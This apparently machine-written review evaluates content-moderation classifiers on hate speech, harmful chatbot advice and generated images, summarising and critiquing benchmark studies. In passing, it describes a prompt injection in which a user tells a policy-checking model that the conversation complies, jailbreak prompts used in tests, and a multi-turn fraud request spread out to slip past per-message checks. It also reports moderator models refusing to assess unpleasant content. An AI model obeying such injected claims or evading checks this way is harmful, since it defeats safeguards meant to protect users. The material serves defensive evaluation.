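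Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because OpenAI's service was 95% accurate on Reddit posts, and so was another classifier that caught none of the toxic ones.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) covers tweets in several languages. For each language, the researchers chose the best classifier from Perspective and a group of open models. In every language, fully automatic moderation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or left up a substantial share of the hate speech. Most of the false alarms were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group. The classifiers' scores were still useful for deciding which tweets people should review first.

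The number of reviewers also made a large difference in the study's simulation. With the staffing that platforms reported, reviewers could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. A developer who adds a language to a chatbot therefore needs people who can read flagged messages in that language, even if the classifier handles it well.

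### Newer models and machine-written text

OpenAI and Microsoft have since replaced the services that *Lost in Moderation* tested, and Perspective is about to close. Microsoft's replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, differs so much from Azure Content Moderator that the old error rates are weak evidence of how it performs. The study by Achara and Chhabra also used OpenAI's old model, so developers can't treat its figures as current either.

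Becker and colleagues compared the old and new OpenAI models on hateful and harmless texts that language models had written and people had labelled. Both models had an F1 score of 0.838. The new model's precision was 82% and its recall was 85%. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 scores.

The F1 score varied greatly with the model that wrote the text. But a higher share of hateful texts also raises the score, even if the classifier is no better. For comparison, the last column shows the F1 score for flagging every text, calculated from the number of hateful and harmless texts in each set.

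| Text written by | Share hateful | OpenAI omni-moderation | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.61 | 0.43 |

Becker and colleagues take the lower score on GPT-4's text as a sign that detectors do worse on newer models. But some of the drop comes from the smaller share of hateful texts, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4's hate was harder to recognise.

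On posts written by people, omni-moderation scored only 0.52. How openly a text expresses hate probably matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. Many of the machine-written texts came from prompts designed to produce open hate, so the comparison doesn't show that moderation works better on chatbots than on social media. On ToxiGen's machine-written sentences, which are mostly implicit, the old OpenAI model missed about as much as it did on SBIC's human-written posts (54% and 53%), while the other four services missed more.

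There is little evidence about hateful text from the newest chatbots, partly because they refuse to write it. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS, two of the more recent models that Becker and colleagues tried, produced no hateful texts, even with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. A small model from Mistral produced 1,253. Omni-moderation did best on this newer collection, but another OpenAI model had supplied most of the labels, which probably helped its score.

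The current OpenAI model still has trouble with reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which at least five members of the relevant community had labelled. Many posts that the community read as friendly or proud got raised scores for hate and harassment. Many that it read as derogatory scored close to zero for hate, especially those containing a slur against women. (The paper also describes written explanations from omni-moderation, but OpenAI documents only scores and flags, so the scores are the safer evidence.)

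The community members had an advantage over the service because the researchers told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, while a moderation API receives only the text. A better classifier could make more use of the wording, but whether some posts are hateful depends on who wrote them. Switching to a downloadable classifier wouldn't necessarily help, since WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses as harmful.

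## Harmful answers from language models

Text can be harmful because of its wording, as with an insult or a threat, or because of what someone can do with it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his grandmother can't read English, and asks what he should say a document is so that she will sign her flat over to him. The chatbot answers: "The annual gas safety form. She only needs to sign the last page." The answer is politely worded, but he could use it to trick her into giving up her home.

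Chatbots rarely insult people unprompted, but people regularly ask them for advice. So for developers who check a chatbot's output, dangerous advice is often a bigger worry than insults.

### Why a classifier built for abuse misses dangerous advice

Even a perfect classifier would let the answer about the form through if its categories covered only hate, threats, sex, violence and self-harm. Advice is also harder to judge than abuse, because while a slur is a single word, recognising bad advice may require knowledge of the subject and of what the reader wants to do.

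*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for methods "to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help hiding risk. To someone who doesn't know the term, the request looks like a routine accounting question.

OpenAI's two "illicit" categories, added in September 2024, cover part of this gap. The general one is for advice on wrongdoing, such as OpenAI's example "how to shoplift", and the other is for wrongdoing that involves violence. The general category should cover the answer about the form, if the classifier can recognise it as advice on fraud. Neither is meant for unintended errors, such as a wrong drug dose or a security hole in program code.

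*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models from before and after this change, along with other services and open-weight classifiers. The test texts are synthetic requests, statements and conversations, not answers collected from chatbots. The researchers took more than 1,000 rules from published policies and had language models with weak safeguards write texts that broke those rules. They also had models write harmless texts on the same subjects. Each text is labelled according to the instructions given to the model that wrote it. The table shows recall in four of the eight fields.

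| System | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, old text model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 9% | 5% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53% | 33% | 37% | 80% |
| WildGuard (open-weight) | 77% | 64% | 50% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (open-weight) | 86% | 74% | 55% | 90% |
| Moderator based on GPT-4o | 76% | 56% | 33% | 90% |

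The new categories probably explain much of OpenAI's gain in cybersecurity, although the whole model changed at the same time. Azure's near-zero results are unsurprising because it has no category for crime. Bedrock has a misconduct category and did far better, so the choice of commercial service matters a great deal here.

OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless finance texts. Half the texts were harmless, and its F1 score of 16.6% is almost the highest possible with a recall of 9.1%. By the same calculation, the GPT-4o moderator also seems to have flagged almost none of the harmless texts, while Bedrock may have flagged about one in eight.

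### Tests on chatbots' answers

The test set in *ExpGuard* contains 1,188 answers about finance, medicine and law. GPT-4o wrote the harmful questions around technical terms, with instructions to avoid openly harmful words, and other models wrote the answers. Three language models then labelled each answer, and the researchers kept it only if at least two gave it the same category. Some of the researchers, who had worked in banking, checked the finance labels.

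OpenAI's service had an F1 score of 0.6% on these answers and Azure's had 2.6%, compared with 77.4% for WildGuard, 84.2% for Llama Guard 3 and 92.7% for the researchers' own classifier. Going by the published percentages, about 670 of the answers were harmful, and OpenAI's service caught about two of them and Azure's about nine.

These results are weaker evidence against the two services than they seem. The paper doesn't specify which OpenAI model it tested, so it may have been the old one, which lacks the illicit categories. The labels also cover unqualified professional advice and misinformation, which neither service claims to detect. Some of the labels are debatable. One answer labeled harmful lists ordinary steps for questioning jurors, and is harmful only because the user wants to keep people with diverse viewpoints off the jury. Another explains arbitrage betting, which is often legal.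 The bankers agreed almost perfectly with the models' labels for answers, but they were revising those labels rather than labeling the answers from scratch, which may have raised the agreement.

Still, both services would give a developer of a medical or financial assistant almost no protection against this kind of harm. An open-weight classifier would help much more, but even one with a high F1 score can miss many harmful answers when it is set to flag few harmless ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, Llama Guard 3 caught an average of only 48% of the harmful ones across the three fields.

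Choi and colleagues also ran the services on five public sets of more general answers, most of which people had labelled. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test set | Answers | OpenAI | Azure | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 15.7% | 34.7% | 84.1% |
| SafeRLHF | Two for each of 1,000 prompts | 9.7% | 20.1% | 64.2% |
| HarmBench | 602 | 20.6% | 35.2% | 86.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 84.1% | 37.1% | 83.5% |
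| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 37.1% | 26.6% | 75.8% |

OpenAI's score on Aegis 2.0 is hard to reconcile with the others and may be an error. Without it, the service's average falls from 33.4% to 20.8%. These test sets date from 2023 and 2024, and many of the answers come from small models of that time, so the sets are mainly useful for comparing services. *PolicyMem* (2026) reports F1 scores between 72% and 94% for a newer open-weight classifier, the small Nemotron-Safety-Reasoning model, on unsafe answers from five datasets, four of which overlap with those in the table.

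Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported real-world incidents for *RealHarm* and found 68 harmful conversations with enough published text to use. GPT-4o drafted a harmless version of each conversation by correcting the chatbot's replies. The researchers edited these drafts and labelled the conversations themselves.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
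|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| Azure, with its jailbreak detector | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral | 29 | 19 |
| Llama Guard, with a jailbreak detector | 29 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, given written categories | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given written categories | 60 | 3 |

(The paper lists a false-positive rate of 39.58% for Mistral, but that is the share of its flags that were wrong. It flagged 19 of 68 harmless conversations, or 28%.)

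More than a third of the incidents involved false information. In one, Meta's BlenderBot told a user that a former Dutch member of the European Parliament was a terrorist. OpenAI's moderation service has no category for such claims, which partly explains its low recall. Because there were only 68 conversations, the service's true recall on incidents like these could plausibly be from 6% to 22%. The researchers warn against using the dataset as a quantitative benchmark.

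The scoring also favoured services that check one message at a time. In a harmful conversation, a flag on any message counted as a success, including the user's, but in the corrected versions only flags on the chatbot's messages counted. Azure's jailbreak detector could therefore score a success by flagging a user's manipulative message, even if it detected nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer.

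Google's Model Armor did poorly on *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. It was the only commercial moderation API tested on answers. On 600 general answers per language, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.67 in English and averaged 0.61 in the seven other languages. Guessing would score about 0.5, because roughly half the answers are harmful. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.92 and 0.87, and GPT-4o scored 0.90 and 0.88. Some of the gap may come from Model Armor's coarse confidence levels, which can't rank answers as finely as a continuous score. The answers came from existing English datasets, and fluent speakers corrected machine translations of them.

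OpenAI's service does much better when the harm is in the wording. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested safeguards with 94 pieces of hateful material hidden inside ordinary text, and people judged the models' responses. Models responded harmfully to at most about 5% of the pieces when OpenAI's service was the safeguard, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo did so for more than 30% with the original Llama Guard. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each with OpenAI's service lowered the rate to about 1%. An open-weight classifier that is better than OpenAI's service at detecting bad financial advice may therefore not be better at detecting hate.

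### Asking a general model to apply a written policy

Developers can also have a general language model judge each answer against rules they write. For the man with the form, a suitable rule would be: "Do not help a user get someone's signature by misdescribing a document."

The developer first writes down what the policy forbids and what it allows. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes such a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI made for applying written policies. The policy forbids declaring a medical treatment safe without mentioning uncertainty or advising the user to see a professional, and it allows general educational information. Without the list of what is allowed, a model may flag every mention of medicine.

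The program then sends the policy and the conversation to the model. *AdaGuard* (2026) puts the policy in the model's system instructions and the conversation in a separate section marked as untrusted. Otherwise, a user could write "this conversation follows the policy" and the model might treat it as an instruction. The model returns a verdict in a fixed format, such as 0 or 1 or the identifiers of the broken rules, and the program decides what to do with it.

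The program must also handle cases where the moderating model refuses to assess unpleasant content. In its tests, *GuardReasoner* (2025) counted such refusals as harmful or refused content. Doing the same in a product would be cautious, but it would block some harmless conversations about difficult subjects.

#### Accuracy

General-purpose models given written categories did best by far on the real incidents. They had an advantage because their instructions contained the same categories the researchers used to label the conversations. But a developer who writes a policy gets much the same advantage, since the model applies the product's own rules to answers instead of a vendor's.

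Long policies are much harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations averaging about 13 turns and asked them to list every rule each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote everything using invented concepts. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Experts reviewed a sample and agreed with more than 90% of its labels. The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right rules.

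| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a strict measure. A typical conversation broke five or six rules, and a model that missed just one got no credit, even though its answer would have been good enough for a product that only needed to block the harmful response. Because typical conversations broke several rules, the test is also little help in estimating how often a model would flag a conversation that broke none. The scores exclude cases where the model refused to answer, which made up 7.9% of the cases given to GPT-5.5. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 now have more capable successors, which may do better.

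Asking about one rule at a time helped gpt-oss-safeguard a lot when rules had exceptions, partly because the researchers put the relevant exceptions next to each rule. A developer could organise a long policy the same way. With independent rules, a common mistake was to match words without checking who had said them or whether the speaker agreed. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated views that the chatbot had only reported, or had rejected, as the chatbot's own. Hate classifiers make a similar mistake with quoted slurs, so switching to a general model doesn't remove the problem.

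A small model may be too unreliable to justify its lower price. *AdaGuard*'s four-billion-parameter version, trained specifically to read policies, was 89% accurate on one test and 72% on another. *Omni-UBench* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general model that accepts text, images and sound, scored 80.3 out of 100 for safety, but largely because it flagged so much, including many harmless requests.

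Opinion on this method has changed quickly. When OpenAI was promoting GPT-4 for moderation, Boicel (2024) concluded in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* that language models weren't ready. She based this partly on her own experiments with slurs, which she called "not scientific". The later tests are better evidence, and they support using general models when the policy is short and fits the product.

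#### Cost and delay

The model has to process the policy again for every check. In *SafePyramid*, a conversation and its policy together averaged 1,600 tokens at the simplest level and 4,300 at the hardest. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million input tokens, a million checks a month would cost $800 with the short policies and $2,150 with the long ones. At $5 per million, a more typical price for a leading model, they would cost $8,000 and $21,500. Checking 16 rules separately takes 16 requests instead of one. OpenAI's moderation API is free, and Azure charges about $1,140 to check a million short exchanges.

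Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the cheapest of the ten general models they tested but came close to the best on their more lenient measure of accuracy.

A fixed classifier only returns scores, whereas a general model may write out its reasoning first. If it writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens a second, the user waits an extra three seconds. Turning the reasoning down would save time. This made little difference to GPT-5.5's accuracy when the rules were independent, but made the results clearly worse when the policy included exceptions and invented concepts. A developer who needs fast checks is therefore better off with a short policy and independent rules.

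### Answers that are harmful only in context

The answer "The annual gas safety form. She only needs to sign the last page" contains nothing for an output check to flag. The harm is in the question, so the check needs to receive the question as well as the answer.

However, including the question can also make a classifier flag safe answers. Tasawong and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on answers with and without the questions. When both question and answer were harmful, it flagged the question but passed the answer in 16% of pairs if the question was included with the answer, and in 26% if it wasn't. But including the question also raised the share of safe answers to harmful questions that it flagged from 1% to 4%. If a chatbot properly refused to help the man with the form, the classifier could therefore block the refusal because of what he had asked.

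The opposite case is a harmful answer to an innocent question. Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of these pairs, often rating both the question and the answer as safe. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the pairs may be borderline. The benchmark counts "sensitive" questions as safe but "sensitive" answers as harmful, and it uses that label for content that might upset people or on which annotators couldn't agree. Even so, developers have good reason to check the answer when the question looks harmless.

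Harm can also build up over several messages. The man might mention early on that his grandmother would never agree to give up her flat. Later he asks what a gas safety form looks like, then asks for a covering note to go with one, and finally asks for a translation of the note. Each answer is ordinary by itself, and so is the last question and answer read together.

In the *RealHarm* tests, the OpenAI, Azure and Perspective APIs scored each message separately, and Mistral's processed only the last turn. The general models were given the whole conversation. Kang and colleagues found that most classifiers did better on conversations than on single requests, including 13 of the 14 they compared on cybersecurity. The conversations in their tests reveal the user's intention gradually, so the later messages contain extra clues. A real user with bad intentions may never state them, in which case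 more context won't help.

Advice can be harmful because the person receiving it is distressed. *RealHarm* includes Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, among the chatbots that went offline after an incident. Tessa gave some users tips on losing weight. The same tips would be ordinary in a fitness app, so an API that received only the answer would be unlikely to flag them.

A chatbot's answer can be harmful because of what it leaves out. If a user hints at suicide and the chatbot changes the subject, its answer contains nothing harmful to detect. Le Jeune and colleagues count missed warning signs and failures to direct people to help as a separate hazard. To judge the response, a moderator needs the whole exchange and a policy that specifies what a good response includes.

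### Moderation scores as a research measure

Researchers also use moderation APIs to measure how harmful a model's answers are, because the scores are cheap and easy to compare. This is risky when the method being tested optimizes for the same score.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a way to make a model's answers safer without retraining it. The method adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. It sends the model's answer to OpenAI's moderation API and takes the highest category score. If that score is 0.1 or more, it tries small random changes to the embeddings, estimates which changes lower the score and adjusts the embeddings accordingly. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.1, or for up to ten rounds.

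On 2,000 harmful prompts designed to get around safeguards, the number of flagged answers fell from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1, to zero for three other models, and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3. Saglam and Kalogerias describe this as a guarantee that the resulting content will be harmless, at least for the models where it worked.

The results don't support that guarantee. Only 218 of Llama's 2,000 answers triggered any adjustment. Many of the other 1,782 were probably refusals or harmless replies, but any harmful answers the API missed stayed unchanged. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers and the API catches 12% of them, about the share OpenAI's service caught in *RealHarm*. The method could remove all 120 flags and still leave 880 harmful answers unchanged.

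A lower score doesn't prove that an adjusted answer is safe, either. If the chatbot's first answer to the man is "Trick her by saying it's the gas safety form," the word "trick" might raise the illicit score. Dropping the word could lower the score while leaving the advice just as useful to him. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a polite answer can contain detailed instructions for a crime, but they still measure success with the API.

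The answers were also short, at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a model that began with a long introduction might not have reached the harmful part. Safe refusals can also get high scores, which would overstate harm. The cut-off of 0.1 has a weak basis, since the paper presents it as common practice and cites a developer's blog post.

Even two measures from the same API can move in opposite directions. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) evaluates its own safety method with both a harmfulness rate and a harmfulness score from OpenAI's service. On one set of controversial prompts, the method raised a small Qwen model's harmfulness rate from 0.27 to 0.35 but lowered its score from 0.02 to 0.006. A researcher who published only one measure could report either an improvement or a setback.

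In a better test, people would label answers from before and after the change, including unflagged ones. The study of hidden hateful material came close to this. It used OpenAI's API as the safeguard and people as the judges, so a harmful response that the API missed could still count against the API.

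## AI-generated images

A developer who runs an image generator can check each prompt as text, but also has to check the image itself, because the prompt doesn't determine what the image will show. In a test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, prompts that asked for sexual content produced it 47.6% of the time. Prompts about self-harm produced violent images 71.9% of the time and images of self-harm 34.5% of the time.

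The same test is the best evidence on how commercial services handle generated images. The researchers used 1,500 images from five open models, 250 made from ordinary news captions and the rest from prompts that asked for one of five harms. Eight people rated the images for each harm as none, mild, moderate or extreme, with at least four votes per image. The researchers averaged the votes and treated everything from mild upwards as harmful. They compared these ratings with results from OpenAI's moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and Google's open-weight classifier ShieldGemma, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

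Each cell of the table gives recall first, then precision. The numbers of harmful images are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| Harm | Harmful images | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 184 | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Violence | 516 | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Self-harm | 94 | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
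| Hate | 234 | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 183 | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

When OpenAI's service flagged an image for sexual content, violence or self-harm, it was nearly always right. But it missed 128 of the 184 sexual images and 80 of the 94 that showed self-harm. Rekognition caught more than twice as many sexual images, but it also raised about 71 false alarms, compared with one from OpenAI's service.

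Rekognition's recall for self-harm also looks much better than OpenAI's, but it may not measure self-harm detection. The percentages work out to 349 flags each for self-harm and violence, so the researchers may have counted the same labels for both. If so, Rekognition flagged these images because they were violent.

ShieldGemma's precision for sexual content was oddly low at 10%, when flagging images at random would have given about 12%. Yet *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), by Google's ShieldGemma team, reports 87.6% precision and 89.7% recall on the team's own generated images. The two groups defined sexual content differently, but a gap this large could also come from a problem in how the researchers ran the model.

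The misses have three causes, and each needs a different fix.

### Harms the service doesn't check in images

OpenAI checks for hate only in text, so its 4.3% recall for hateful images doesn't measure the quality of its classifier, and a lower threshold would not help it detect hate. The researchers used the service's highest score across its categories, so the few hateful images it flagged presumably contained something else, such as gore. The 3.5% precision isn't a sign of false alarms either, since many of the other flagged images may have been violent or sexual.

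When a moderation service doesn't cover a type of harm, the fix is to add one that does. Rekognition has labels for hate symbols, which cover swastikas but not degrading caricatures. It was right every time it used these labels in this test, but it caught only about 16 of the 234 hateful images.

The accuracy of Microsoft's image API also varies widely by type of harm. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran it on six sets of images, each containing one kind of harm. Its accuracy was 88% on sexual images, 65% on images of hanging and 61% on violence, but zero on weapons, gunmen and cigarettes. Xu and colleagues attribute such zeros to a lack of training on that kind of content. None of Microsoft's four categories covers tobacco, which explains the zero for cigarettes. The violence category could include guns, but a picture of a gun that nobody is using may not count as severe enough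 to flag.

### Harmful images that score below the threshold

OpenAI's moderation API checks images for self-harm and usually scored self-harm images higher than other images, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95. But only 14 of the 94 self-harm images scored 0.5 or higher.

Here the fix is a lower threshold. The paper doesn't list recall at other thresholds, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.66, so some threshold would have caught at least half the self-harm images with about a third of the flags correct. Even if every flag were correct up to 50% recall, that half of the curve would contribute only 0.50 to the area, and precision over the other half would have to average 32% to supply the remaining 0.16. The real trade-off may well be better.

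That calculation applies to a test set in which 6% of images showed self-harm. In a product where the figure was 0.1%, the same threshold could produce more than a hundred false alarms for every correct flag. That would overwhelm human reviewers, but an image generator can discard each flagged picture and make another. If doing so takes only a few seconds and a little computing, a low threshold makes sense even when most flags are wrong.

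OpenAI's scores also ranked sexual content well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.92 against 0.83 for Rekognition. This comparison is unfair to Rekognition, which by default omits labels below 50% confidence. Its 0.83 is what a yes-or-no verdict with the same errors would score, so the researchers probably kept the default. The test can't show how well Rekognition would do at a lower threshold, but it suggests that lowering OpenAI's threshold from 0.5 could catch many more sexual images.

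### Images whose meaning the classifier doesn't recognise

All three systems had an AUC-ROC between 0.46 and 0.49 for stereotypes, so they did no better than guessing, and changing the threshold would not help. Giakoumoglou and colleagues call this a fundamental failure to detect stereotypes. That slightly overstates the result, because OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes. Tests in which researchers asked a classifier directly about the harm are better evidence.

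One such test, *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), gave OpenAI's GPT-4V, an early general model that could read images, a definition of hate that included hateful symbols and negative stereotypes. GPT-4V did worst on hate out of eleven categories, with an F1 score of 0.42. It missed 14% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Both GPT-4V and another classifier missed images of a tattooed swastika and a well-known antisemitic caricature.

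Images from newer generators are harder to moderate because they can include readable posters, diagrams and documents. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication. The poster contains no blood, nudity or hate symbols, so a classifier that looks for these would have nothing to detect. The eleven generators they tested refused an average of only 2.5% of requests for such images.

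Zhu and colleagues then ran several detectors on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types.

| Detector | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general written policy | 62.6% | 0% |
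| Qwen3-VL 8B, judging in steps | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, judging in steps | 90.8% | 0% |

Adding the prompt nearly tripled the share that Llama Guard 4 caught. Developers of image generators can easily do this because they always have the prompt.

The largest gain came from splitting the judgement into steps. For the poster, a model would check whether it gives advice about medication, whether following the advice could injure someone, and whether the drawings and layout make the advice easier to follow or believe. It would also look for context that removes the harm, such as a heading that presents the poster as an example of what not to do. The program flags the image only if all three conditions hold and there is no such context. This averaged 1.57 model calls per image, compared with one for the general policy.

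These figures probably overstate how well the stepwise method works. The researchers wrote its conditions around the same five harmful uses they had used to design the benchmark, such as fake evidence and imitation of an authority. A product would also receive harmful images that fit none of them. Although the method flagged none of the 200 harmless images, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%. The study included no commercial moderation API, so it shows what could fix this kind of error but not how often OpenAI's or Amazon's service makes it.

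### Doubts about the main result

Recall was low in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues partly because they counted mild cases as harmful. The raters' instructions gave a suggestive pose or outfit, without nudity, as an example of mild sexual content. OpenAI's service could reasonably allow such an image. The researchers repeated the analysis in an appendix, counting mild cases as harmless. The table shows how recall changed.

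| Harm | OpenAI, mild harmful | OpenAI, mild harmless | Rekognition, mild harmful | Rekognition, mild harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 44.4% | 70.7% | 81.5% |
| Violence | 68.6% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 72.6% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 19.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Hate | 4.3% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 13.2% |

The percentages imply that OpenAI's service flagged only about one of the 60 mildly sexual images, while Rekognition flagged 29. Some of the difference between the two services therefore comes from how they define harm. But OpenAI's service also missed 69 of the 124 clearly sexual images and 49 of the 61 that clearly showed self-harm, so its definition explains only a small part of its misses.

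The panel of raters was small and culturally uniform, with five men and three women, all of Greek background. This matters little for sexual content, violence and self-harm, where the raters agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.80 and 0.85 for those categories, but 0.61 for hate and 0.62 for stereotypes. The raters disagreed, for example, about whether a rally with British flags implied hostility to outsiders. People who know British politics well might each have reached a firm answer and still disagreed with one another.

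All the prompts were in English, so the results may not apply to slogans in other languages or to symbols that are hateful mainly in other cultures. The image models were also fairly old. Two were community versions of Stable Diffusion models, and the newest, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, date from 2024. Their images sometimes contained misspelled or distorted words, which a moderation service may fail to read. Current generators write legible text, so a service that reads text in images might catch more, but better generators can also produce subtler harm, such as the medication poster. The researchers also switched off the models' external filters. A commercial generator's own filters would stop some harmful images before they reached a moderation API.

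*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It uses OpenAI's service as its main safety classifier because the service agreed with human labels more often than the alternatives did. The study also covers a newer type of open generator, built on language models that can produce pictures.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the low recall. In the test with 1,500 images, OpenAI's service agreed with the raters about sexual content for 91% of the images because most weren't sexual, but it missed 70% of those that were. Closer agreement with people is a good reason to prefer one classifier to another, but it doesn't measure how much harmful content gets through.

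Leng and colleagues then used OpenAI's service to count unsafe images, including hateful ones, from seven generators. Since the service doesn't check images for hate, their count of hateful images is probably too low.

### Whether generated images are harder to classify

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that moderation services miss generated images because their makers trained them mainly on real ones. Distribution shift of this kind is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, which would have required running the services on comparable real images too.

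Qu and colleagues made that comparison, but with open classifiers and general models instead of commercial moderation APIs. They collected about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half from an online gallery of AI-generated pictures, and three of the researchers labelled them. The table shows F1 scores for some of the classifiers. A dash means the classifier doesn't cover that category.

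| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violence, real | Violence, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

NudeNet and Q16, which were trained only on real images, did worse on generated ones. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. Distribution shift would produce this pattern. But LLaVA, a general model, also did better on generated images, and GPT-4V's overall score was about 0.71 on both, so generated images are not harder for every classifier. The comparison is a little rough because a larger share of the generated images were harmful, which tends to raise F1 scores.

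Many of the generated images that classifiers got wrong were in an artistic style, and others combined several small pictures in a grid, as some image generators do when they offer a choice of results. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, Qu and colleagues made painted and grid versions of 17 real images that the classifiers had judged correctly. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painted style grew stronger or the grid grew larger. This suggests that both features contribute to the mistakes, but 17 images are too few to measure the size of the effect.

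For the commercial services, the closest comparison uses two studies. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, sent three services 1,000 images from a large pornography dataset. OpenAI's service flagged 91.2%, Rekognition 96.2% and Google's SafeSearch 98.5%. In the other study, OpenAI's service caught only 44.4% of the clearly sexual generated images and Rekognition 81.5%. Distribution shift could explain the gap, but so could more explicit images in the pornography dataset. The studies also counted flags differently, as Alecci and colleagues used OpenAI's own flags and the other study used a threshold of 0.5. *Old Tricks, New Models* also found that all three services' decisions could be unstable on altered images whose content people could still recognise.

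Two other results count against synthetic origin as the main cause. ShieldGemma did worst of the three systems on sexual content and violence, although Google had trained it on both generated and real images. OpenAI's service ranked generated images very well for sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it can make sense of them. Distribution shift may still lower its scores and push harmful images below the threshold. If so, a developer could correct for it by recalibrating on generated images.

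Training on generated images is the more thorough remedy. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on their own collection and tested it on 800 images from other generators, where its F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4V. OpenAI's customers can't retrain its service, so setting a new threshold is the practical choice for them.

### False alarms on art, medicine and news

A service that catches more harmful pictures may also block more legitimate ones. Suppose a generator makes 100,000 pictures a month and 1% of them are sexual. At the error rates in the test with 1,500 images, Rekognition would catch about 707 of the 1,000 sexual pictures and wrongly flag about 5,300 others. OpenAI's service would catch about 304 and wrongly flag about 75, but the estimate of 75 is based on a single false alarm in the test and could be several times too low. The estimate of 5,300 for Rekognition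 is probably too high for an ordinary product, because many of the harmless images in the test came from prompts that had asked for something sexual.

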